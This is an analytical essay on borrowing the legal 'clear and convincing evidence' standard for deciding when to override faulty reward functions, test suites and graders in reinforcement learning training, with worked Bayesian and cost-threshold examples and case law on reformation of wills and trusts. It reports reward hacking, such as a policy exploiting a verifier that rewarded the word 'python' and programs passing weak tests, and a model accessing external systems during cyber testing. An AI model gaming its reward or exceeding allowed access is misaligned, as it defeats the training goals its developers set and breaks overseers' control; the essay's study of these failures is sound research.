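# Setting a "Clear and Convincing Evidence" Threshold for Overriding Objectives in Machine Learning Training

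## What it means to override a training objective

A training objective is the rule that scores a machine learning system's output during training. The people who write these rules sometimes get them wrong. For example, a test suite might reject a correct program, or a grader might give full marks to an empty answer. A training team that notices such an error can accept the score or override the objective by departing from it. One proposal, which borrows a standard of proof from American courts, is to follow the written objective unless there is clear and convincing evidence that it departs from what its designers intended. Applying this standard requires making "clear and convincing" measurable, which draws on law, statistics and, above all, machine learning.

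### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, a verifier scores it, and the training algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The verifier can be a program, such as a set of unit tests for code the policy writes, or another model that judges the output. When nobody can write a program to check the output, teams often use a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer.

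Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, set out the version behind most open reasoning models. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. A method by the name of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then gives each answer an advantage, which fixes how hard the update pushes toward it or away from it:

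advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a coding run has 10,000 tasks, each a written problem with its own test suite, and the policy writes eight programs per task. If two of the eight pass on one task, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

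This calculation uses only the score. A program that passes because the tests are weak gets the same +1.73 as one that passes because it solves the problem. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### The written objective and the intended one

The specified objective is the reward function, test suite, grader or reward model that training actually optimizes. Designer intent is what its designers wanted it to reward. Evidence of intent must come from something other than the objective's own score, because otherwise the objective would be right by definition.

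*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap between a written reward and what its designer wants with an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that encounters lava may drive straight in. The paper proposes treating a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

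A specification error occurs when the specified objective, working as written, rewards or punishes contrary to the designer's intent. Suppose that 2% of the test suites in the coding run, or 200 tasks, have such errors. The 2% is an assumption for the arithmetic, and audits of real datasets and graders have found rates well above it. Some of the 200 suites accept bad work. For example, a suite that tests only the three inputs printed in the problem will pass a program that merely stores three answers. Others reject good work, as when the problem asks for every customer who shares the highest balance and the suite accepts only the first. The team does not know which 200 tasks are bad.

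The team sees apparent conflicts, which are cases where some signal contradicts the specified objective. For example, a reviewer may dispute a test result, or a second judge may give a low mark to a program that passed. Often the objective is fine and the reviewer has misread the problem.

Gupta and Joshi note that intent is also partly a matter of choice. A correct answer reached through flawed steps should earn nothing if the designer wants valid reasoning, but full marks if she wants only correct answers. They also separate a judge's wrong verdict from a wrong scoring rubric, because a better judge fixes only the wrong verdict. For an override, both count as specification errors, since the policy learns from the verdict whichever part of the grader is at fault, but the difference matters when the team picks a repair.

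### Bad objectives and bad learning

Strange behavior by the policy is, on its own, weak evidence of a specification error, because it can also come from the learning process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists wrong objectives and undesirable behavior during learning as separate accident risks. A teaching exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how similar the two can look.

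Jueng's agent moves on a five-by-five grid. It starts in one corner and gets a reward of +10 for reaching the opposite corner. Entering either of two pits ends the episode and normally gives a reward of -10. Each ordinary step gives -0.1, and a reward loses 5% of its value for every step of delay. Jueng changed the pit reward to +5 and trained the agent ten times. It ended in a pit all ten times, and did the same in all ten runs with the pit reward at +20.

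The grid is small enough that Jueng could compute the best policy exactly. The goal is eight steps away and is worth 6.38 at the start, after step costs and delay. The nearest pit is four steps away. With a pit reward of +5, the pit is worth about 4.0, so the goal is still the better choice under the written reward, and the agent has failed to learn the best policy. Because the pit is closer and ends the episode, the agent has few chances to discover anything better. With a pit reward of +20, the pit is worth 16.86, and walking into it is the best policy under the written reward. The best policy changes from reaching the goal to entering the pit at a pit reward of 7.774.

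Only the +20 case is a specification error. At +5, the goal still ranks first, and an agent that explored enough would find the goal, though one could object that any positive reward for a pit is a mistake. Jueng's paper reports an initial misreading of the +5 case as reward hacking, the usual term for earning reward in a way the designer would not endorse.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a large language model, so the check that settles the question on the grid isn't available. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that realistic training runs have both faults at once. A finite model, finite data and an imperfect optimizer each leave the trained model short of its objective, and the objective falls short of intent because human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write out in full. They conclude that developers need to limit how hard they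 optimize general-purpose systems. If every objective departs from intent somewhere, an override rule also has to require evidence of a departure in the case at hand, because proof of a departure somewhere would count equally against every objective.

### Kinds of override

An override is any departure from the specified objective during training. The kinds differ mainly in how much of the run they touch.

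| Override | What the team does | Reach in the coding run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a sample | Leaves one program out of the update | One program of the eight on a task |
| Change a reward | Gives one program a different score | One program, with the push reversed |
| Withdraw a task | Removes the problem and its suite until someone repairs them | All eight programs, every time the task would have come up |
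| Stop the run | Halts training | All 10,000 tasks |

The two mildest overrides, ignoring a sample and changing its reward to 0, have different effects. In the earlier task, where two of eight programs passed, suppose a reviewer suspects that one of the two cheated. With no override, the suspect program gets an advantage of +1.73. If the team ignores it, the other passing program is now one success among seven, and its advantage rises to +2.45. If the team instead changes the suspect's reward to 0, the suspect's advantage becomes −0.38, and the update pushes the policy away from writing such a program. If the reviewer is wrong, ignoring the sample wastes a good program, but changing the reward teaches the policy to avoid good programs of that sort.

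Withdrawing or repairing tasks is less precise, but it can be efficient when the faults are concentrated in a few tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected reward for wrong programs.

Stopping a training run is rare and expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards. That is a good reason to stop, but it requires no proof that the objective was wrong, so the pause is a poor precedent for a rule about specification errors.

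### What the team has to prove

An override rests on three claims:

1. The specified objective departs from designer intent in this case.
2. The designer's intent in this case was such-and-such.
3. The replacement serves that intent better than the written objective does.

Showing that a written reward is unreliable does not establish what its designer wanted instead, as Alice's robot illustrates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they are thinking of, and they use this assumption to infer which rewards Alice might have meant from the one she wrote. Her environment contained no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behavior there, and her written reward cannot help the robot tell them apart. The robot therefore has good grounds for distrusting the written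 reward on lava but almost none for saying what Alice wanted instead. In their solution, the robot acts cautiously and plans a route around the lava because lava might be bad. In their simulated tests, this did substantially better than reading the reward literally.

The test suite that accepts only one of several tied customers puts a team in much the same position. The problem statement and the tests disagree, so one of them must be wrong, but the team cannot tell which from the disagreement alone.

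The third claim can fail even when the first two hold. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a language model wrote repair tests for coding tasks, and 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. A team that adopted the repair tests would have made the objective worse, even though it was right about the original fault.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Let W stand for "the objective is wrong in this case", R for "the objective is right" and E for the evidence. The rule gives P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) ÷ P(E), and the same with R in place of W. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E):

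P(W | E) ÷ P(R | E) = [P(W) ÷ P(R)] × [P(E | W) ÷ P(E | R)]

The posterior odds that the objective is wrong equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the share of cases in the population that are specification errors. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the objective is wrong than if it is right. Converting the posterior odds to a probability gives the posterior, which is the probability that the objective is wrong given the base rate and the evidence.

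In the coding run, 2% of the suites are bad, so the prior odds that a suite is bad are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If a detector flags 80% of the bad suites and 5% of the sound ones, its likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. A flag then raises the odds to 16 to 49, a probability of 16 ÷ 65, or about 25%. Counting tasks gives the same answer. The detector flags 160 of the 200 bad suites and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so about one in four of its 650 flags is correct.

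Sound suites outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. This tends to surprise people because the detector seems accurate. To reach a posterior of 90% (odds of 9 to 1), the team would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 441. A second signal as strong as the detector would bring the posterior to about 84% if its errors were independent of the detector's, which is a strong assumption for two language models trained on similar data.

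The calculation covers only the first of the three claims. A 99% posterior probability that a suite is wrong does not establish what the designer wanted from it.

### Why presume that the written objective is right

No laboratory is publicly known to train under a "clear and convincing evidence" rule, though an internal policy could contain something like it. No published paper appears to propose such a rule in those words. The closest proposal is *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), which recommends putting legal standards into a language model's instructions so that the model follows the spirit of a directive more than its letter. It addresses how to state goals but sets no level of proof for departing from them.

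Overrides already happen without such a threshold. Researchers at Harvard's engineering school analyzed widely used safety datasets and found that human annotators often override what the written principles suggest, with little structure or oversight. A stated threshold would at least make those departures visible and comparable.

Work on obedience in robots supports setting the threshold high. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a person who gives orders and a robot that can obey or act on its own estimate of what she wants. If she sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is accurate, a robot that acts on its best estimate never does worse on average than one that obeys. This result favors overriding, but it no longer holds when the robot's model lacks features that she cares about. In their simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often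 and could do worse than one that followed every order. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They conclude that, until the models are better, robots should "err on the side of obedience".

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a check that carries over to training rather well. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in the paper's simulation) and records how often its own inference would have led to the same action. Frequent disagreement suggests that its model of the person is missing something, and it should go on obeying. By the same logic, if a team has reason to believe that about 2% of its test suites are bad, but its detectors dispute a third of them, it should suspect the detectors first.

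*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) offers similar evidence from real people's demonstrations. Some people simply perform a task, while others choose demonstrations that teach. Even with the teachers, a robot that assumed it was being taught did slightly worse than one that took the demonstrations at face value, although this difference was not statistically significant.

Neither experiment involves a language model or a test suite, and Milli and colleagues' people are simulated, so the experiments support the argument only by analogy. The analogy still holds on the most important point, which is that an override is only as good as the overrider's model of what the designer wanted, whereas the objective is at least something the designer wrote down herself.

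The presumption against overriding an objective has a drawback, because some specification errors do severe damage if left uncorrected. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this error, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier.

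## The legal standard and its use in correcting written documents

Courts also have to decide when evidence is strong enough to disturb an existing arrangement. In American law, the standard of proof sets how sure a judge or jury must be before ruling for the side that has to prove its case. Most civil suits require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal trials require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence falls between the two, and courts use it when a mistake would deprive someone of more than money, for example when a state wants to end a parent's rights to a child.

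### Two cases that define the standard

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely against their will. The Court reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. A preponderance standard divides it about equally, which the Court thought unfair to a patient who could lose far more from a wrong decision than the state could. The Court also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis depends on interpretation and a state might never reach that certainty, so people in serious need of treatment would go untreated. It added that doctors and relatives would continue to observe the patient and could get a wrong commitment corrected.

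The point about diagnosis applies almost unchanged to training. Designer intent also has to be interpreted, and a rule requiring near-certainty about it would leave many specification errors in place. The point about later correction applies less well. A team can restore a withdrawn task, but it can undo the effect of a wrongly changed reward only by returning to an earlier copy of the model.

The U.S. Supreme Court defined "clear and convincing evidence" more fully in *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984). Colorado wanted to divert water from the Vermejo River, which rises in Colorado, but only farms and industries in New Mexico had ever used the river. The Court held that Colorado could have the water only if its evidence produced "an abiding conviction" that its factual claims were "highly probable". It reasoned that cutting off established users does certain and immediate harm, while the benefits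 of a new use may be speculative and remote. It therefore concluded that the state seeking the change should bear most, but not all, of the risk of error.

Colorado lost. It complained that New Mexico used water inefficiently but identified no specific measure that would save any. Nine years after first proposing the diversion, the company that wanted the water had no construction plan and had not studied how its proposed reservoir would operate. A team that shows a test suite is unreliable but has no tested replacement is in a similar position.

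### Rewriting a document to match its author's intent

The closest legal parallel to an override is reformation, in which a court rewrites a document because its words do not match what its author meant. Courts can reform contracts, trusts and, in a growing number of states, wills, but they generally require clear and convincing evidence first. Section 415 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many states have adopted, allows a court to reform a trust's terms, "even if unambiguous" (as quoted by PTM Legal), to match the intention of the settlor, the person who created the trust. Colorado Statutes' *Reformation to Correct Mistakes* (2023) extends the rule to other documents that transfer property at death, and expressly requires proof of both the author's intent and a mistake of fact or law that affected the terms. Section 12.1 of the Restatement (Third) of Property, an influential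 summary of American property law, has the same two-part test.

These are the first two claims behind an override, and the law requires strong proof of each. If a court knows only that a document is mistaken, it has no basis for choosing the replacement wording.

The California Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Estate of Duke* shows why the second part matters. Irving Duke wrote a will by hand that left his estate to his wife, or to two charities if he and his wife died at the same moment. His wife died five years before he did, and the will did not cover that possibility. His nephews claimed the estate under the default rules of inheritance, and the lower courts refused to consider other evidence of what he wanted because the will's words were clear. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a court may reform even an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence establishes both a mistake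 in expressing the author's intent and the specific intent he had when he wrote it. It sent the case back so that the charities could try to prove both.

Duke's will has the same kind of gap as the reward that Alice wrote for her robot without thinking of lava. The court required evidence that Duke himself had intended the money to go to the charities, even though giving it to them seems like a sensible way to fill the gap.

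State statutes word the rule differently, which matters to anyone copying it. The Maine Legislature's *Reformation to correct mistakes* requires proof that a mistake affected "both the settlor's intent and the terms of the trust". *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 415* uses "or" instead of "and". Read literally, neither version requires proof of what the settlor intended, although a court can hardly conform a trust to an intention that nobody has established. A training rule should copy the clearer wording.

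The North Carolina General Assembly's *Reformation to correct mistakes* keeps the two-part test but allows reformation only where the terms are ambiguous. This would be a poor model for training. A test suite is a program and gives a definite verdict on every output, so it is never ambiguous in the legal sense, however badly it reflects what its designer wanted. North Carolina's restriction would rule out correcting it at all. (A written rubric for a model judge could be ambiguous, so the restriction would protect the two kinds of objective very differently.)

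The law also recognizes two kinds of mistake, which Greenleaf Trust's *Reforming a Trust 25 years Later* (2024) describes, citing the official comment on section 415. In a mistake of expression, the terms misstate what the settlor wanted, often because the drafter made an error. In a mistake of inducement, the terms match what the settlor wanted, but she wanted it because she was wrong about a fact or the law.

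The test suite that accepts only one of several tied customers could result from either kind of mistake. If the designer knew about ties but forgot to write a test for them, she made a mistake of expression, and her notes or the problem statement may prove it. If she believed that no two customers could have the same balance, she made a mistake of inducement. The suite then matches her plan, so the team needs evidence of her false belief and of what she would have wanted without it. That evidence is harder to find, especially if the suite is the only record of her thinking.

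One reason to protect the written text is that other evidence of intent can be unreliable. The author of a will is dead by the time anyone disputes it, and the people who testify to what she meant may stand to inherit. This reason is weaker in training, where the designer is often a colleague who can explain what she meant. But she may misremember, or describe what she wants now rather than what she wanted when she wrote the tests.

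The case for a high standard also depends on how good the alternative is. In *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*, Vars (2010) asked which standard best carries out people's wishes when someone claims that a person lacked the mental capacity to make a will. His working answer is clear and convincing evidence, but it depends on ten assumptions. One concerns the default rules of inheritance, which typically apply when a court throws out a will. The better those rules match what people want, the less harm a wrong decision against the will does. Vars concludes that any choice of standard is tentative without data that nobody can realistically collect. Training teams have an advantage because they can test a replacement objective before they rely on it.

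### What number judges have in mind

The cases define the standard in words, but researchers have asked judges to express it as a percentage, and the averages agree fairly well. The largest recent survey, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), asked 124 judges at training conferences between December 2007 and April 2012 to give a percentage from 0 to 100, in steps of five points, for each of six legal standards. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) used a similar questionnaire, sent to every federal judge in 1981, and 170 of them put a number on clear and convincing evidence. Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) compared judges with jurors and students, but asked only about preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

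| Standard | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*: mean (standard deviation) | McCauliff: mean | Simon and Mahan: judges' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 54.4% (5.4) | 55.3% | 61% |
| Clear and convincing | 73.4% (10.6) | 75.0% | Not asked |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% (7.0) | 90.3% | 89% |

Judges disagree most about the middle standard, as measured by standard deviation. In the coding run, where 2% of the test suites are bad, the average of 73.4% corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 135. A judge one standard deviation below the average would accept a ratio of 83, while one the same distance above it would require 257. Two independent detectors, each with a ratio of 16, give a combined ratio of 256, which would easily satisfy the average judge but fall just short for the stricter one. If a training team adopts the phrase "clear and convincing evidence"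 without a number, the decision can therefore depend on who applies it.

The 124 judges were a convenience sample, and all but three of them sat on state trial courts. More seriously, judges in all three surveys reported what the words mean to them, but their answers were not checked against their rulings. A judge who says 73% may in practice find the standard met only when she is nearly certain. The surveys also did not measure how often judges are right when they feel 73% sure. The figures help rule out extreme readings of the phrase, such as 51% or 99%, but they can't show that 75% is the right threshold for training, because that depends on how much harm errors would do.

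Jurors may not recognize a middle standard. Simon and Mahan's 69 jurors, from one county in Illinois, put preponderance at 7.7 out of 10 and reasonable doubt at 7.9, leaving almost no room for a standard between them. The judges put them at 6.1 and 8.9. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court suspected that people understand the middle standard less well than the other two, but admitted that there were no directly relevant studies.

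### Whether the standard changes decisions

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that numbers communicate a standard better than legal definitions do. In 1985 the psychologists Kagehiro and Stanton gave students different definitions of the burden of proof. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, changing the legal wording had no effect on verdicts, but raising a stated figure from 51% to 71% to 91% made the students progressively less willing to find against the defendant. A later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports the same pattern and adds that a legal definition combined with a number also worked. It attributes this to the scale, since a reader can place 71% between 0 and 100 but has no endpoints for placing "clear and convincing".

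Students in a mock trial differ greatly from a team reviewing test suites, and mock-jury studies as a group have given inconsistent results. Still, these experiments tested the same change that a training team would make, adding a number to the legal phrase, and it had the intended effect.

Asking for a probability can also change a verdict. Simon and Mahan played a recorded homicide trial to jurors and students. Of the jurors who gave a verdict first, 51% said guilty, compared with 38% of those who first estimated the probability that the defendant did it. The figures for students were 20% and 9%. Each group had only 32 to 44 people, and the researchers had not predicted the effect. If the effect holds for people reviewing training objectives, a form that asks for a probability before a decision would produce fewer overrides even with the threshold unchanged.

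Evidence from real courts is scarcer. *The standard of proof at adjudication of abuse or neglect* (Provencher, Gupta-Kagan and Hansen, 2014) compares American states that set different standards for proving that a parent abused or neglected a child. Of the eight states with usable data, Ohio and Pennsylvania required clear and convincing evidence, and the other six required only a preponderance. For a one-year-old in a neglect case that reached trial, the paper's model predicts a finding for the state 81% of the time under preponderance and 40% under the higher standard.

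That is a large difference, but the study can't establish that the standard caused it, because the two states may differ from the other six in many other ways. The overall effect of the standard was not statistically significant, although its interactions with the type of abuse were. The data did not record verdicts, so the researchers counted the state as the winner whenever a further hearing followed the trial. Nobody knows which parents had neglected their children, so a fall in findings could mean fewer false accusations, more missed neglect, or both.

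The study is more suggestive about what happens before trial. Its model predicts that caseworkers in states with the higher standard visit more often during an investigation and take fewer cases to court. A high threshold for overrides could likewise change behavior before anyone applies it. Reviewers might collect better evidence, or they might stop reporting faults they expect to have trouble proving. A team that counts only approved overrides would not notice the drop in reports.

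### The dispute over putting a number on proof

Most judges dislike numerical standards. Over 90% of the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey opposed a system in which jurors estimate a probability and the court turns it into a verdict. Several of McCauliff's respondents objected that proof is a qualitative judgment and that the meaning of a percentage depends on context.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes *In re As.H.*, a 2004 District of Columbia case in which a robbery victim identified a boy as one of her attackers and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. There was no other evidence against him. Two of the three appeal judges overturned the finding of guilt, partly because Simon and Mahan's survey indicated that hardly any judge would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and none would accept 70%. The dissenting judge, Michael Farrell, called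 the effort to quantify that standard "a search for fool's gold". He objected to letting small differences on an inexact scale override a trial judge's assessment of a witness. He had a point about the scale, since the victim was rating how sure she felt, which is not the same as the probability that the boy was guilty.

Laurence Tribe, a law professor, made the best-known case against mathematical proof in trials in 1971. He worried that numbers would overwhelm evidence that is hard to quantify. He also thought jurors would take a stated percentage to mean that convicting a certain share of innocent people is acceptable, and would lower their standard as a result. Richard Posner, a federal judge, wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help in investing, gambling and scientific research but are unlikely to help a jury.

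Posner's objection has little force against using numbers in training, which is much closer to scientific research than to a jury room. Tribe's concern about symbolism also matters less, because an override does not condemn anybody. Tribe's first concern still applies, because a detector's score is easier to put into a formula than a designer's half-remembered explanation of her tests, and a team could trust the score simply because it is a number.

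The replies to these objections are mostly about consistency. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, conceded that any percentage is somewhat arbitrary but thought setting one was justified because it makes decisions more uniform. His survey of the ten judges in his district supports him. Their figures for clear and convincing evidence ranged from 60% to 75%. One judge called the standard "elusive and unhelpful", and another put preponderance at 51% but could not give a number for any higher standard. In 2005, Harry Saunders went further and argued that vague standards violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because two juries could see the same facts and reach different verdicts just by reading the words differently.

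A number can create false precision, though. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, criticized NASA for turning engineers' subjective judgments into figures while ignoring the historical record, which produced risk estimates that were far too low. This seems to be the most serious warning for a training team. A rule that requires 90% confidence doesn't work if reviewers who report 90% are right only half the time, so the number is useful only if someone compares stated probabilities with outcomes.

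### A high probability based on little evidence

Lawyers also disagree about what a standard of proof measures. McCauliff traces a long argument over whether it refers to the decision-maker's degree of belief or to the quantity and quality of the evidence. The two often go together, but they differ when a claim is probable and hardly anyone has looked into it.

Suppose one contractor wrote some of the test suites in the coding run, and the team checks 20 of them and finds 15 faulty. Another suite by the same contractor then has roughly a 75% chance of being faulty, which is above the judges' average for clear and convincing evidence. If the standard is only a probability, the team has met it for the first claim without reading that suite.

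That seems wrong, and *Colorado v. New Mexico* helps explain why. The U.S. Supreme Court required "hard facts, not suppositions or opinions", and specific evidence about how New Mexico could improve its use of water. General statements about inefficient irrigation projects were not enough. The contractor's record is a hard fact, but it concerns other suites and doesn't show what is wrong with this one, which programs it misjudges or what its designer wanted.

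The 75% estimate could also change easily. It corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 that the suite is bad. If a reviewer then reads the suite and finds nothing wrong, and that result is 16 times more likely for a sound suite than for a bad one, the odds fall to 3 to 16, or a probability of about 16%. Suppose a second suite is also at 75%, but the reviewer has already read its tests, run a known correct solution and questioned the designer. New evidence could still change this estimate, but the team has no easy ways left to find any. The second suite is therefore ready for a decision and the first is not, even though both started with the same probability of being wrong.

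Some scholars would define the standard without probabilities. Vars cites a reading by the legal scholar Michael Pardo, in which evidence is clear and convincing when the explanation that includes the disputed fact is clearly and convincingly better than the explanations that leave it out. For the tied customers, the team would have to compare "the designer forgot about ties" with "the designer wanted only the first customer and the problem statement is loosely worded". This approach requires people to name the alternatives, which a probability does not, but "clearly and convincingly better" is no easier to measure than "clear and convincing".

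A training rule can keep the number and still deal with the contractor's suites by requiring checks of each case before anyone changes a reward. At a minimum, someone should read the test suite, run it against a known correct solution and, where possible, ask the designer what she meant.

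## Setting the number from the costs of error

The judges' average of 73.4% reflects how they read a legal phrase, but a training team needs a threshold based on the costs of its own mistakes. A wrong override has cost C_wrong, and a missed specification error has cost C_missed.

Let p be the posterior probability that the objective is wrong. Overriding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Leaving the objective alone has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

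p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_missed)

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the same rule, written in odds, for a regulator deciding whether to prohibit an activity. The regulator should prohibit it when the odds that it is harmful exceed the loss from a mistaken prohibition divided by the gain from a correct one. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, so a team that adopts a 75% threshold treats a wrong override as three times as bad as a missed one. A team that adopts 50% treats them as equally bad. For criminal trials, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) mentions a standard between 90% and 99%, which implies that a false conviction is 9 to 99 times as bad as a false acquittal.

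The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes alone do not justify a high threshold, because they usually make both mistakes worse. For example, when a training run is expensive, more money is lost whether it is interrupted by mistake or allowed to go wrong.

C_missed covers only the harm that the override would have prevented. If a wrong override does three times as much harm as a missed error, but the available repair would remove only half of the missed error's harm, the ratio becomes 6 to 1 and the threshold rises from 75% to 86%.

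The base rate is already part of p, so a team that also raises its threshold because bad suites are rare counts their rarity twice.

### Why one threshold cannot serve every override

Suppose a reviewer suspects that one passing program in the coding run cheated. The team can keep the program's score, leave the program out of the update, or change its reward to 0. The costs below are assumptions, measured in units of one wasted program.

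| Action | Cost if the score is right | Cost if the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 0 | 6 |
| Ignore the program | 1 | 2 |
| Change the reward to 0 | 7 | 0 |

Keeping a wrong score is harmful because the update pushes the policy toward cheating. Ignoring the program avoids this but doesn't discourage the cheating, so some harm remains.

Compared with keeping the score, ignoring the program raises the cost by 1 if the score is right and lowers it by 4 if the score is wrong. The threshold for the probability that the score is wrong is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If a detector's flag on a program gave a posterior of 25%, as the flag on a suite did earlier, a single flag would be enough.

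Changing the reward needs much stronger evidence. The team should compare it with ignoring the program, since that milder option is available. Changing the reward costs 6 more than ignoring the program if the score is right and saves only 2 if the score is wrong, so the threshold is 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 75%. With these costs, the team keeps the score when the probability that it is wrong is below 20%, ignores the program between 20% and 75%, and changes the reward above 75%.

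The losses from stopping the run are on a different scale. One pass through the 10,000 tasks, at eight programs each, produces 80,000 programs. Suppose a halt loses as much as one wasted pass, and a fault in a verifier shared by all the tasks would waste twenty passes before anyone noticed. The threshold for stopping is then 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 1,600,000), or about 5%. If the suspected fault affects only one suite, twenty passes with it lose at most 8 × 6 × 20 = 960 units. The threshold rises to about 99%, so the team should withdraw that task and let the run continue.

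A single threshold of 75% would work badly here, because the team would carry on even if there were a 50% chance that the shared verifier was faulty. Carrying on would then have an expected cost of 800,000 units, compared with 40,000 for stopping.

Kaplow's own examples differ just as widely. In one, a patient has a 20% chance of having a dangerous condition, and the loss from treatment is a hundredth of the gain if she has the condition. She should have the treatment even if her test results were completely uninformative. In the other, given the evidence, an activity has about a 98% probability of being harmful, but the loss from mistakenly prohibiting it would be 100 times the gain from correctly prohibiting it, so the regulator should still allow it. Kaplow concludes that the ratio of loss to gain varies too much between situations for any fixed multiplier to work.

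If the costs are calculated afresh for every case, a reviewer who wants an override can always find costs that justify it. In will contests, Vars thinks consistency between cases matters more than letting each jury weigh the costs. A reasonable compromise for training is to fix thresholds in advance for each kind of override and each extent of suspected fault. The cost estimates can be fairly rough. If the true ratio is anywhere from half to double an estimate of 3 to 1, the right threshold lies between 60% and 86%.

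### Every override, or overrides on average

Under the cost formula, a 75% standard means that each override must have at least a 75% chance of being right, not that 75% of all overrides must be right.

Suppose the team makes 100 overrides, 80 with a posterior of 85% and 20 with a posterior of 35%. If the posteriors are accurate, 68 of the first group and 7 of the second will be right, for a total of 75. The team has met the average standard, even though 20 of its overrides were more likely to be wrong than right.

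If a wrong override does 3 units of harm and a right one prevents 1, the 20 weak cases cancel the entire benefit of the 80 strong ones. The strong cases prevent 68 units of harm and cause 36, a net gain of 32. The weak cases prevent 7 and cause 39, a net loss of 32. In general, when a wrong override does three times as much harm as a right one prevents, a team whose overrides are right exactly 75% of the time does no better than a team that never overrides anything.

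If a team overrides only when the posterior in each case is above 75%, the share of its overrides that are right will average well above 75%. For example, if 1,000 disputed suites have posteriors spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the team would override 250 of them, and about 219 of those overrides (87.5%) would be right. With a threshold of 50%, it would override 500, and 75% would be right. A standard that required only an average of 75% would therefore let the team decide each of these cases on a preponderance of the evidence.

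The ratio between the two kinds of error can also differ from the cost ratio used to set the threshold. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many readers have taken this to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a 91% threshold need not produce ten false acquittals for each false conviction, because the actual ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell the guilty from the innocent. Among the 1,000 suites, a 75% threshold reflects a cost ratio of 3 to 1 but produces about 281 missed overrides and 31 wrong ones, a ratio of about 9 to 1.

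An average error rate is still useful for checking a team's record, and statistical methods can certify it, but the team can't use it to decide whether to make the next override.

### Vars's model of will contests

The higher threshold also produces more mistakes in total. On the 1,000 suites, the team makes 250 mistakes at 50% and about 312 at 75%. Vars gets the same result for wills, using the same even spread of probabilities, but still argues that the higher standard is better.

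His reason is that the law of wills exists to carry out people's wishes, and the two mistakes do not damage those wishes equally. The standards give different results only when the probability that the person who made the will lacked mental capacity is between 50% and 75%. On average, 62.5% of the people in this range lacked capacity and 37.5% had it. The higher standard upholds their wills, while the lower one invalidates them and divides the property under the default rules of inheritance.

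Let G be the chance that a will matches its author's wishes if she had capacity, B the chance if she lacked it, and I the chance that the default rules match her wishes. The higher standard is better when

0.375 × G + 0.625 × B > I

Vars takes G to be 1. Four studies comparing real wills with the default rules give values of I from 0.20 to 0.31. Even if B is zero, the left side is 0.375, so the calculation still favors the higher standard.

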